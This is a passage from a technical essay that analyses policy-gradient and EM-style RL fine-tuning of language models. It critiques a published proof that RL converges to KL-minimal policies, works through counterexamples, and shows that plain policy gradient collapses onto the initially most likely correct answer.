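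Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) also uses exponential weights. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) describe a simplified version and test it on 31 simulated control tasks. For each state, they sample several actions from the last policy and weight each by exp(Q/η), where Q is an estimate of the total future reward after the action. They choose η so that the reweighted distribution stays within a set KL divergence of the last policy. They then fit a neural network to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, with a second KL limit on how much the network's policy can change. They add this second limit because the network can overfit a small sample of actions and because errors in Q can make the weights wrong.

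Ghosh and colleagues describe all these algorithms as two operators applied in turn. An improvement operator turns the policy into a better distribution, which may lie outside the policy class. A projection operator then finds the nearest policy in the class. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) lists the improvement operators of four methods, including advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The table below applies these operators to the base model in the prime-number example, with a temperature τ of 0.46, so that exp(1/τ) is about 9.

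| Method | Target proportional to | Target for "2", "3", "5", "1", "4" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | π · Q | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 |
| MPO | π · exp(Q/τ) | 0.18, 0.40, 0.32, 0.05, 0.05 |
| AWR | π · exp((Q − mean)/τ) | 0.18, 0.40, 0.32, 0.05, 0.05 |
| PPO with an entropy bonus | exp(Q/τ) | 0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 0.03, 0.03 |

The first target is the filtered model, and the next two are the tilted distribution with a success rate of 0.9. AWR's target equals MPO's because the constant subtracted in the exponent cancels when the probabilities are normalised. PPO's target does not contain π. The entropy bonus, a term that favours varied responses, pulls the policy towards an even spread over the correct answers and away from the base model's proportions. PPO's projection also reverses the arguments of the KL divergence, to KL(policy‖target), so PPO is not a form of EM.

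An aggressive target can lead to a suboptimal policy if the policy class cannot match it. Ghosh and colleagues raised Q to a power greater than 1 in a navigation task with four rooms, where the model used the same parameters in every room. Learning was faster at first, but with the ordinary KL fit it converged to a suboptimal policy. When they changed the divergence used for the fit, or gradually lowered the power to 1, learning stayed fast and reached the optimum. They know of no fit that is guaranteed to preserve the optimum under exponential weights. For a single response with a binary reward, this problem does not arise, because raising 0 or 1 to a power greater than 1 does not change it. Exponential weights also cause no problem in that case, because the average of exp(r/τ) is 1 + (exp(1/τ) − 1) J, which increases with the success rate J.

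With language models, the E-step returns to plain filtering. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) samples written reasoning for each question, keeps the samples that end in the right answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. When the model fails a question, STaR gives it the answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Hinted responses don't follow the current policy's distribution, so this part is not an E-step. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh et al., 2023) drops the hints. Its method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per problem, filters them with a binary reward, and fine-tunes on those that pass. Both methods restart each fine-tuning run from the original pretrained model. The restart would make no difference with a perfect M-step, because the best fit depends only on the target, but ordinary fine-tuning stops early, so restarting probably keeps the result closer to the pretrained model.

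In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues used a version at the other extreme, which they call 1–0 Reinforce. It gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which they describe as sampling from the model and running SFT on only the correct answers. Since the samples always come from the current model, this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with each M-step reduced to a small update. On their science questions it behaved much like GRPO, which also gives negative weights to wrong responses. This suggests that the EM description covers most of what GRPO did on that task, even though it doesn't allow negative weights.

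### What alternating projections converge to

EM alternates between two kinds of projection, whereas Csiszár's 1975 convergence theorem covers only I-projections. The theorem applies to linear sets, each consisting of all distributions that give certain functions fixed expected values. The procedure projects a starting distribution onto the first set, projects the result onto the second, and continues through the sets in rotation. If the sets have a common member at a finite divergence from the starting distribution, the sequence converges to the I-projection of the starting distribution onto their intersection.

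Survey analysts use this procedure to make a table match known totals. Suppose a two-by-two table has probabilities (0.40, 0.10) in its first row and (0.20, 0.30) in its second, and every row and column should total 0.5. The rows already do, but the columns total 0.6 and 0.4. Rescaling the columns moves the row totals away from 0.5, and rescaling the rows then moves the column totals away again, but by less. Each rescaling is an I-projection by Jeffrey's rule. Repeating them converges to a table with rows (0.355, 0.145) and (0.145, 0.355), which is the closest table to the original with the required totals.

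The proof uses an identity that resembles Pythagoras' theorem. If p′ is the I-projection of p onto a linear set, then every r in the set satisfies

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)

The last term doesn't depend on r, so each projection lowers the divergence of every r in the intersection by the same amount, and their order from closest to furthest never changes. The limit lies in the intersection and has zero divergence from itself, so it is the closest member at the end and must also have been the closest at the start.

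This reasoning does not carry over to EM's M-step because the M-step varies the right-hand argument of the divergence. When the policy class is an exponential family (policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalisation), the M-step also has a Pythagorean identity. If π′ is the M-projection of q_t, then KL(q_t‖π) = KL(q_t‖π′) + KL(π′‖π) for every π in the family. But this identity compares divergences from q_t, which changes every round, rather than from a fixed successful policy r. An M-step can change which of two successful policies is closer to the current policy.

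In 1984, Csiszár and Tusnády proved that if both sets are convex, the divergence between the two sequences in this second kind of alternation converges to the smallest possible divergence between the sets. A set of distributions is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. If the policy class contains several fully successful policies, the smallest divergence is zero and each of them attains it. The theorem then guarantees that the success rate approaches 1, but it doesn't determine which of these policies the sequence approaches.

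Many policy classes are not convex, either. For example, a coin toss between "yes yes" and "no no" does not choose the two words independently. Amari's geometry of probability distributions covers such cases with two kinds of flatness. Linear sets, such as the always-correct distributions, are m-flat, and exponential families, such as the two-word policies, are e-flat. With one set of each kind, every I-projection and every M-projection has at most one solution, so each EM step is unique, but the final result can still depend on the starting point. With the two-word policies, EM approaches "yes yes", approaches "no no", or stays at a success rate of 0.5, depending on where it starts. For EM in general, Wu proved in 1983 that under mild conditions the limits are stationary points of the likelihood, where its gradient is zero.

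*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2009) uses the same alternation outside reinforcement learning, to train text classifiers with few or no labelled examples. A user might specify that about 95% of documents containing the word "windows" are about IBM computers rather than Macs. The I-projection finds the distribution over labels that is close to the current model and roughly meets this requirement, and the M-projection refits the model to that distribution. Both steps optimise one joint objective. The constraints can involve patterns that the model cannot represent, such as a rule that a citation names its journal at most once. The M-projection then keeps only as much of the constraint as the model can express, just as a limited policy class keeps only part of the filtered model.

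### When success depends on luck

The E-step treats a whole attempt as something the policy chooses. If the environment is random, part of the attempt depends on the environment instead, and conditioning on success changes the probabilities of that part too. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) discusses this problem.

Suppose an agent can book a flight through one of two websites. The first works 90% of the time and the second 50%, and the base policy uses each half of the time, so its success rate is 0.7. Among its successful attempts, 64% used the first site and 36% the second. No policy can produce this distribution of successful attempts, because the site works in all of them and the agent can't control whether a site works. An agent that chooses between the sites in the same proportions succeeds only 76% of the time. The distribution's KL divergence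 from the base policy's attempts is −log 0.7 = 0.36 nats, of which 0.04 come from the choice of site and 0.32 from the sites always working.

Ghosh and colleagues note that in a random environment, even an unrestricted policy class may contain no policy that produces the reweighted distribution, which makes the projection step necessary. EM still works, and the success rate again cannot fall. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the M-step, which fits only the agent's choices. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the first site by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the success rate rises towards 0.9 over many rounds, whereas one round would have been enough in a deterministic environment.

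A worse problem is that exponential weights can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose one action always earns 0.5, and another earns 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average reward. With weights of exp(3r), however, its average weight is exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, while the gamble's is 0.4 · exp(3) + 0.6 ≈ 8.6. Conditioning therefore favours the gamble by almost two to one, as if the agent could control the outcome. Levine avoids this by restricting the E-step to distributions that keep the environment's true probabilities, so that only the agent's choices can change. In this example, the weights then depend on each action's average reward, and the safe action gets the larger weight, exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 against exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3. MPO avoids the error in a similar way, since its Q-values average over the environment's randomness before it applies the exponential.

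A model that writes one answer for a deterministic checker has no luck in its environment to condition on. When an agent browses websites, talks to simulated users or runs unreliable tests, success depends partly on luck, so −log s no longer measures how far the policy has to move. In the booking example, the best policy always uses the first site. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.69 nats, about twice −log 0.7, and it still fails one time in ten.

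## Does the published proof of convergence hold?

Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) state their convergence theorem for the simplest case, in which a model gives one response to one prompt and a deterministic checker scores it. Theorem 5.2, in the main text, assumes a finite set of responses, a binary reward and a convex policy class, and gives an exponential family as an example of such a class. It states that, under "suitable regularity conditions", policy gradient converges to the KL-minimal policy, which has the smallest KL(trained‖base) of all the policies in the class that always succeed.

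Proposition A.4, in the appendix, spells out the conditions:

- The policy class is an exponential family with full support, so every policy in it gives every response some probability.
- The class contains at least one fully successful policy.
- Either every M-step is exact, or the errors of the M-steps add up to a finite total. The error ε_t is the amount by which KL(q_t‖π_{t+1}) exceeds the smallest value that the class allows.

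In the abstract of both versions, Shenfeld and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning is "implicitly biased towards KL-minimal solutions". Reinforcement learning can have this bias without converging to the minimum.

Nobody seems to have published a critique of the proof, but some later work seems to conflict with the theorem. Dymetman writes that a KL penalty "resolves the REINFORCE degeneracy" by selecting the filtered model. If plain policy gradient already selected that model, there would be no degeneracy to resolve. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which is teaching material, repeats the claim that on-policy sampling biases reinforcement learning towards KL-minimal solutions. It adds that maximising the training objective is exactly equivalent to minimising a KL divergence only with the penalty.

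Other convergence theorems for policy gradient do not settle the question. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a softmax result that concerns only the expected total reward. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) establishes convergence to a particular policy, but it assumes a single optimal action, so there is only one optimal policy.

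The counterexamples below do not come from the literature, but each takes only a few lines of arithmetic to check.

### The steps of the proof

The proof begins with two sound lemmas: rejection sampling performs EM's E-step, and the policy gradient has the same direction as the M-step's gradient.

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude from these lemmas, in Theorem A.3, that training with policy gradients is equivalent to alternating exact projections. That doesn't follow, because two procedures can move in the same direction at first but end at different policies. In the prime-number example, one REINFORCE step with a learning rate of 1 lowers KL(filtered‖policy) from 0.69 to 0.59 nats, while a complete M-step lowers it to zero.

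The proof of Proposition A.4 relies on citations to establish where the alternation ends. For exact M-steps, it uses the Pythagorean identities of information geometry and cites Dempster, Laird and Rubin, Csiszár, and Amari and Nagaoka. For inexact M-steps, it cites Wu's 1983 paper and a 2005 paper on generalised alternating minimisation. But neither Wu's theorems nor Csiszár and Tusnády's theorem determines which of several fully successful policies the alternation reaches. No correct theorem could do so under the proposition's assumptions, because the alternation ends at the wrong policy in some cases that meet those assumptions, apart from one repairable flaw.

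### One exact step from the base model

The proposition does hold when the policy class contains the filtered model, because EM then reaches that model in one exact M-step and stays there. This case requires neither an exponential family nor a Pythagorean identity.

Even this case violates the assumptions as written. A policy with full support cannot be fully successful if any response is wrong, so the first two conditions can both hold only on tasks where every response is correct. Read literally, the proposition covers only those tasks.

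The natural fix is to expand the policy class to include the limits of its policies, such as the distribution that a softmax policy approaches as the logits of the wrong answers go to minus infinity. The class of softmax policies with one logit per answer then contains the filtered model. This change is minor, and the remaining objections apply to the proof with the change made.

### Exact steps in a limited class

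The proposition is meant to cover policy classes that cannot represent the filtered model, but it fails for them even with exact M-steps. The policies from the earlier example, which choose two words independently, each "yes" or "no", form an exponential family with full support. Suppose a response is now correct if it contains at least one "yes", and the base model's probability of "yes" is 0.6 for the first word and 0.3 for the second.

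A policy in this class always succeeds only if its first word is always "yes" or its second word is always "yes". The closest such policy always begins with "yes" and leaves the probability that the second word is "yes" at 0.3. Its KL divergence from the base model is −log 0.6 = 0.51 nats.

EM converges to a different policy. The M-step sets each word's probability of "yes" to the frequency of "yes" for that word among the correct responses. Every response containing a "yes" is correct, so this step divides both probabilities by the success rate and keeps their ratio at 2 to 1. As the first probability approaches 1, the second approaches 0.5. The KL divergence of this limit from the base model is 0.60 nats.

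| Round | First word "yes" | Second word "yes" | Success rate | KL(closest policy‖current) | KL(EM's limit‖current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

The last two columns show where the Pythagorean argument fails. From round 1 onwards, the fully successful policy that was closer to the base model is the farther of the two from the current model. The first M-step causes this reversal, which an I-projection could not do.

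The probability of "yes" as the second word rises because "yes" is more common in that position among successful responses than among all responses. The extra "yes" answers help only when the first word is "no". The probability of that case goes to zero in later rounds, but nothing then brings the probability of "yes" as the second word back to 0.3.

Exact EM may not even reach full success, as the earlier task with matching words showed.

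Theorem 5.2 asks for a convex class, which most exponential families are not. Convexity does not rescue the result. Suppose that A, B and C are correct answers and D is wrong, and that the class consists of all mixtures of three policies:

- one that gives A or C with equal probability,
- one that always gives B,
- one that gives C or D with equal probability.

The base model mixes the three policies with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Any mixture of the first two always succeeds, so the class contains fully successful policies without adding any limits. One exact M-step gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.357, 0.286 and 0.357, and further EM steps don't change them. The fully successful policy closest to the base model gives each of them one third. Its divergence from the base model is 0.511 nats, compared with 0.516 for the EM solution. The difference is small, but according to the theorem EM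 should converge to the exact minimiser.

### Errors with a finite total

The second part of the proposition allows inexact M-steps as long as their errors have a finite sum. This part fails even when every distribution is available.

In the prime-number example, the first M-step should return the filtered model. Suppose it returns the even spread over the three primes instead, and every later M-step is exact. The first step's error is KL(filtered‖even) = 0.048 nats, which is also the total error. The even spread is always correct, so conditioning it on success leaves it unchanged. The limit is therefore the even spread, which is not the KL-minimal policy.

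The example also works for softmax policies that never quite reach full success. Suppose each round's policy divides its success rate evenly among the three primes, and the failure rate is 0.1 after the first round and halves in each later round. The errors then add up to about 0.25 nats, and the limit is again the even spread.

Making the total error small doesn't help either. For a small change in a distribution, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If training moves from the filtered model to the even spread in 100 equal steps, each step has roughly a ten-thousandth of the error of making the whole move at once, and the errors add up to about 0.0005 nats. With enough steps, the policy can drift to any other distribution over the correct answers that it can represent, while the total error stays as small as one likes.

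The drift is possible because EM computes each round's target from the current policy, not the base model, so an error in one round carries over into the next round's target. If the errors are summable, every M-step comes close to the best fit, which can ensure that the success rate approaches its maximum. However, the proportions among correct answers can still move away from their starting values.

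### Errors of a gradient step

Plain policy gradient does not meet the condition on errors. For a softmax policy with one logit per answer, the target q_t of each M-step puts all its probability on correct answers, and the policy class can come arbitrarily close to it. The infimum of the divergence is therefore zero, so the error of a step is all of KL(q_t‖π_{t+1}). If f is the failure rate after the step, this error is at least −log(1 − f), which is at least f, so the errors can have a finite sum only if the failure rates do.

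The failure rates shrink too slowly. The gradient with respect to the logit of answer y is

- π(y) · f for a correct answer,
- −π(y) · (1 − f) for a wrong one.

The correct answers' probabilities add up to 1 − f and the wrong ones' to f, so the squared length of the gradient is at most 2f². With very small steps, the failure rate falls at a speed equal to this squared length. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and f₀ is the initial failure rate, it follows that

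f(t) ≥ 1 / (1/f₀ + 2t)

In the prime-number example, the failure rate after time t is at least 1/(2 + 2t). Near full success, each halving of the failure rate takes about twice as long as the one before. With a fixed learning rate, the sum of the errors grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so it has no upper limit.

This calculation shows that the proposition does not apply to plain policy gradient. Gradient training may still end close to the filtered model, depending on how the steps change the proportions among correct answers.

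### The authors' caveats

One of the two caveats Shenfeld and colleagues attach to the proof is that the policies a neural network can represent do not in general form an exponential family, which "may prevent exact convergence" to the KL-minimal policy. They maintain that the theorem still gives a principled explanation for the bias they observe in practice.

The caveat is correct, but the problem arises earlier in the proof. The two-word policies form an exponential family, and exact EM still misses the closest one. A softmax policy with a separate logit for each answer is as flexible as a full-support policy can be, but its gradient steps still violate the error condition. An observed bias towards small KL may be real, but it needs another explanation.

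The other caveat concerns advantages, which GRPO and PPO use in place of the raw reward. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this reduces the variance without changing the expected direction of the gradient. That is true of subtracting a baseline, but standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the expected gradient when there is a single prompt, but with several prompts it also changes the direction. For large groups, the standard deviation at a success rate J is √(J(1 − J)). Plain policy gradient weights a prompt's M-step gradient by J, so a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 gets 50 times the weight of one with a success rate of 0.01. After the division, the weight is √(J/(1 − J)) and the ratio is about 10. GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin(√J)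 over prompts instead of the average of J. Full success on every prompt maximises both averages, but if prompts share parameters, the two methods can lead to different fully successful policies.

This may not affect the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. They list their loss as Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, but they also describe the advantage as a normalised reward.

PPO's clipping is probably less important here. It removes the incentive to change a response's probability further once that probability has moved beyond a set ratio since sampling. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because no probabilities have changed yet. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that it never becomes active if the steps are small enough. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a PPO variant in which clipping limits the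 statistical error caused by large importance weights, which correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that produced the samples.

Algorithms used in practice may also depart from the expected gradient less visibly. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues test for this by training language models on random rewards, which make all policies equally good on average, so the expected policy gradient is zero. Earlier work had found that some combinations of base model and algorithm still improve on certain mathematics benchmarks, so something other than the expected gradient must produce those gains. Oertell and colleagues report that RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient or the natural policy gradient, behave as expected in this test. An argument based on expected gradients is therefore safer for some algorithms than for others.

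### A weaker theorem

On their project website, Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy gradient as "a form of conservative projection", in which each update nudges the policy towards a nearby reweighted distribution. This is accurate for a single update, because the target is the I-projection of the current policy. But many small updates can together take the policy far from where it started, as in the drift to the even spread.

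A correct theorem has to limit the total movement. Suppose the class can represent every distribution over the correct answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence, so an M-step with error ε_t changes the share of any group of correct answers by at most √(ε_t/2). The final shares differ from those in the filtered model by at most the sum of these square roots. Ten rounds with an error of 0.0001 nats each could shift a share by at most about 7 percentage points.

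This version suits rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a few large rounds and a flexible model. It does not cover ordinary policy gradient, because the errors there shrink no faster than 1/t, so the sum of their square roots is also infinite.

The restriction to binary rewards also matters for the conservative picture. Huang and colleagues construct a task with graded rewards and a single prompt, on which the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. They train a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each response, using exact gradients. The expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of an optimal response first becomes exponentially small and takes exponentially many steps to recover. This cannot happen on a single prompt with a binary reward, because the expected reward is then the probability of an optimal response. An individual correct response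 can still lose probability while the total probability of correct responses rises.

The theorem's conclusion would hold if each update multiplied the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor and the success rate approached 1. The correct responses would then keep their relative proportions, and the policy would converge to the filtered model. In the prime-number example, REINFORCE's first update multiplies these probabilities by different factors.

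## Which policy do the gradient dynamics select?

Natural policy gradient multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor in each update and ends at the filtered model. Plain policy gradient does not, and in the same idealised setting it ends with all its probability on the correct answer that the base model gave most often.

The setting has one prompt, a softmax policy with a separate logit for each answer, exact gradients and very small steps. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps, J the success rate and π_i the current probability of answer i. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, give the speed at which each method changes the logit z_i:

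- natural policy gradient: dz_i/dt = r_i − J
- plain policy gradient: dz_i/dt = π_i (r_i − J)

They study a reward for agreement with the model's other answers, but the same formulas apply to a correctness reward. The two speeds differ only in the factor π_i.

### Natural policy gradient keeps the proportions

Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the distribution. For a softmax policy, the gradient of the expected reward J is H r, where r is the list of rewards and H = diag(π) − ππᵀ. The Fisher matrix is also H, so its inverse cancels the H in the gradient and leaves r. Adding a constant to every logit does not change a softmax policy, so r and r − J give the same policy update.

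After time t, the logit of every correct answer has therefore risen by t relative to the wrong ones:

π_t(y) = π0(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Σ π0(y′) · exp(t · r(y′))

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers never changes, so at every moment the policy has the smallest possible KL(trained‖base) for its success rate, and it converges to the filtered model. Because r does not depend on the current policy, exact natural-gradient steps of any size stay on this path.

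Training multiplies the odds of success by exp(t). In the prime-number example, where the base model succeeds half the time, the success rate is 90% at t = 2.2 and 99% at t = 4.6. The failure rate falls roughly as exp(−t).

### The general projection theorem

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a much more general version. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states and chooses an action in each. They compare two policies with a state-weighted divergence:

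D(π, π0) = Σ_s d^π(s) · KL(π(· | s)‖π0(· | s))

The weight d^π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s, with later steps discounted. For a policy with separate probabilities in every state, the natural-gradient flow at time t is provably at the policy that maximises expected reward minus D(π, π0)/t. As t grows, the flow converges to the optimal policy with the smallest D(π, π0), which is a projection of the starting policy onto the set of optimal policies. The shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially with t.

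If the starting policy is uniform, the projection is the optimal policy with the most entropy. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) had already found such a bias in a natural-gradient algorithm. According to Müller and Cayci, it bounds the divergence from the maximum-entropy policy by a term of order log k after k steps, which is not enough to prove convergence.

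In a language model, each state is a prompt followed by the tokens so far. Without discounting, the weight of a state is the trained policy's probability of reaching it, so by the chain rule the weighted sum is KL(trained‖base) over whole responses. Discounting would favour short correct responses. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that most existing theory doesn't cover language-model training because it does not discount. They prove convergence guarantees for natural policy gradient in that setting, but only for the reward it reaches, which several policies may share.

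Suppose the checker is deterministic and the model has separate logits after every prefix h, and let V(h) now stand for the current policy's chance of success from h. The natural gradient changes the log-probability of token a after h at rate V(h, a) − V(h). When these rates are summed over a whole response y, the intermediate values cancel and leave r(y) − J. The probabilities of all correct responses therefore grow by the same factor, and the limit is again the filtered model.

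This guarantee requires a policy class that can represent every distribution. It fails in the earlier task, where at least one of two independent words must be "yes". The two probabilities of "yes" start at 0.6 and 0.3, and natural policy gradient keeps them in that 2 to 1 ratio, so it ends at the same policy as EM instead of the closest fully successful one.

### Plain policy gradient favours the leading answer

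Under plain policy gradient, the logit of a correct answer rises at speed π_i (1 − J), so the gap between two correct answers changes at

d(z_i − z_j)/dt = (π_i − π_j)(1 − J)

This gap is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If answer i is ahead, the ratio grows as long as the policy makes any mistakes. The growth slows as the success rate approaches 1, so the formula alone is not enough to tell whether the ratio grows without limit or levels off at a finite value.

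A conserved quantity settles it. Let Z be the sum of exp(z) over all answers, so that π_i = exp(z_i)/Z. For a correct answer,

d/dt exp(−z_i) = −exp(−z_i) · π_i (1 − J) = −(1 − J)/Z

The right-hand side is the same for every correct answer, so the values exp(−z_i) all fall at the same rate and the difference between any two stays constant.

In the prime-number example, the logits can start at z_i = log π0(i), so exp(−z_i) starts at 1/π0(i), which is 10 for "2", 4.55 for "3" and 5.56 for "5". None of these values can fall below zero, so their shared decrease is at most 4.55. As the value for "3" approaches zero, its logit goes to infinity. The values for "2" and "5" level off at 5.45 and 1.01, so their logits stay finite and their probabilities go to zero.

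The value for "3" must go to zero. The speeds of all the logits add to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant. If the value for "3" stopped above zero, all the correct logits would stay finite. The wrong logits can only fall, and because the sum is constant, they would stay finite too. The failure rate would then not go to zero, which contradicts the proof by Agarwal and colleagues that the expected reward converges to its maximum.

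Plain policy gradient therefore ends with all its probability on the correct answer that was most likely at the start. If several correct answers were tied for most likely, they share the probability equally. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues also derive winner-takes-all dynamics in an idealised model of distinct solution types, in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026). They attribute the underlying observation to two earlier papers, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* by Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026).

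The final policy's KL divergence from the base model is 1.51 nats, compared with 0.69 for the filtered model. Plain policy gradient still has some bias towards small KL, because it goes to "always 3", the closest to the base model of the three policies that always give the same correct answer. These three policies are the corners of the triangle of successful policies, and the KL-minimal policy lies in the interior.

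The extra 0.82 nats equal −log of the leading answer's share of the total probability of correct answers. With m correct answers, that share is at least 1/m, so the extra KL cannot exceed log m. On a hard prompt, the extra KL can be small compared with the unavoidable −log s, and losing all the other correct answers would then barely change the measured KL.

### How slowly the other answers disappear

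The conserved quantities determine the split among the correct answers at each success rate, and numerical integration gives the times. The last two columns show natural policy gradient, which keeps the split at 20/44/36.

| Success rate | Plain: time t | Plain: split among "2", "3", "5" (%) | Plain: KL(trained‖base) | Natural: time t | Natural: KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (base model) | 0 | 20/44/36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
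| 0.9 | 15 | 11/57/32 | 0.41 | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.974 | 46 | 6/69/24 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 104 | 4/79/17 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 790 | 1/94/5 | 1.27 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 (limit) | infinite | 0/100/0 | 1.51 | infinite | 0.69 |

Plain policy gradient slows down because its gradient shrinks as the failure rate falls. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. They also prove a lower bound of order 1/t, so the rate cannot be improved by a better analysis. They assume a single best action for simplicity, but say this assumption can be removed with a little extra work. In the prime-number example, which has three best answers, the failure rate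 eventually falls as about 0.67/t.

The minority correct answers, "2" and "5", disappear even more slowly than the mistakes. Late in training, their combined share falls in proportion to t^(−2/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 times as much training. "3" doesn't make up 99% of the correct answers until about t = 12,000, when the success rate is 99.994%.

The limit is therefore a poor description of a run that stops early. At a success rate of 90%, the policy in the table has a KL divergence from the base model only 0.04 nats above the minimum for that rate, and "2" still makes up 11% of its correct answers. A researcher who measured only the KL divergence at this point would find the policy nearly KL-minimal.

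Early stopping protects diversity much less on hard prompts. Suppose the base model gives the three primes the same relative proportions but succeeds only 1% of the time, with the rest divided equally between the two wrong answers. Plain policy gradient then reaches a split of 4/79/17 among the primes at a success rate of 50%, and 1/94/5 at 90%. The leading answer's logit has to rise a long way before the policy succeeds often, and its gap to the other correct answers keeps widening as it rises. At a success rate of 90%, the KL divergence is 4.33 nats, compared with a minimum of 3.82 for that success rate. The excess is only about an eighth of the total, although two of the three primes have almost vanished.

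Other models of training lack this slowdown. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses. There, the log ratio between the probabilities of two correct responses, p_a and p_b, grows at speed (p_a − p_b)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of correct responses. This speed has no factor of 1 − J, so the log ratio keeps growing even when every response is correct. With an added entropy term of strength ε, the log ratio eventually stays below about 1/ε.

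### Finite samples

When responses are sampled and the group's mean reward is the baseline, each appearance of a correct answer raises its logit by the same amount, so the total rise depends on how often the answer appears. In the prime-number example, a group of eight responses omits "2" 43% of the time. When that happens, the logit of "2" stays the same, and its probability falls relative to that of every correct answer in the group.

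Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change per update in the log ratio of two correct answers' probabilities, π_1 and π_2, is proportional to A⁺ (π_1 − π_2), where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, A⁺ averages close to 1 − J in a large group, which recovers the exact-flow formula. They describe the divergence as accelerating because π_1 − π_2 keeps growing, but this can hold only early in training, since A⁺ shrinks towards zero as the success rate J rises.

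They also argue that a correct answer loses probability whenever the group omits it, but it can gain probability if the update also lowers the logits of wrong answers. For example, if a group contains one correct answer, "3", and seven wrong answers, a small update slightly raises the probability of the absent correct answer "2", because the wrong answers lose more than "3" gains. The probability of "2" still always falls relative to that of the correct answers that did appear.

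Random sampling can also break ties, which exact gradients preserve. Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax policy over 20 tokens, three of them correct, for 300 GRPO steps, with five runs from each of three starting points. When the correct tokens began with equal probabilities, every run concentrated on one of them. Three runs concentrated on the first token, and one on each of the others. When the correct tokens began in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1 or 4 to 2 to 1, every run concentrated on the token that began with the highest probability. The entropy among the correct tokens ended at about 32% of its maximum from the first ratio and 16% from the second. The simulations are small, but they closely match the theory's assumptions, and all 15 runs moved in the predicted direction.

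*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds a similar selection effect in training with a KL penalty. It proves that a correct response is more likely to gain probability if the base model gives it a higher probability.

Once an answer becomes rare, it has little chance of recovering. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible, but a softmax policy never gives an answer zero probability, so a long enough run would sample the rare answer again. By then, the policy may make so few mistakes that the update has almost no effect.

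Sampling causes a different problem for natural policy gradient. The usual estimator divides the update for a sampled answer by that answer's probability. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that this estimator is unbiased but unbounded. In the prime-number example with a learning rate of 0.5 and no baseline, a single draw of "2" raises its logit by 5 and its probability from 10% to 94%, so most later draws are also "2". On average the logits of all correct answers rise equally, but an individual run can collapse onto whichever correct answer it samples first.

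A baseline does not bias the estimator, as *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows, and it makes the jumps smaller. With the success rate as the baseline, the same draw raises the probability of "2" to 58%. The updates stay near the exact path only if the learning rate is small compared with the probabilities of the correct answers. This is not feasible when the answers are whole responses from a language model, because the probability of each response is often tiny.

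### Shared parameters

A neural network has no separate logit for each answer. An update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others that use the same weights. In a simple model of this, each answer has a list of features φ_i, and its logit is the inner product of φ_i with the parameters. Under plain policy gradient, the gap between two answers then changes at

d(z_i − z_j)/dt = Σ_k ⟨φ_i − φ_j, φ_k⟩ · π_k (r_k − J)

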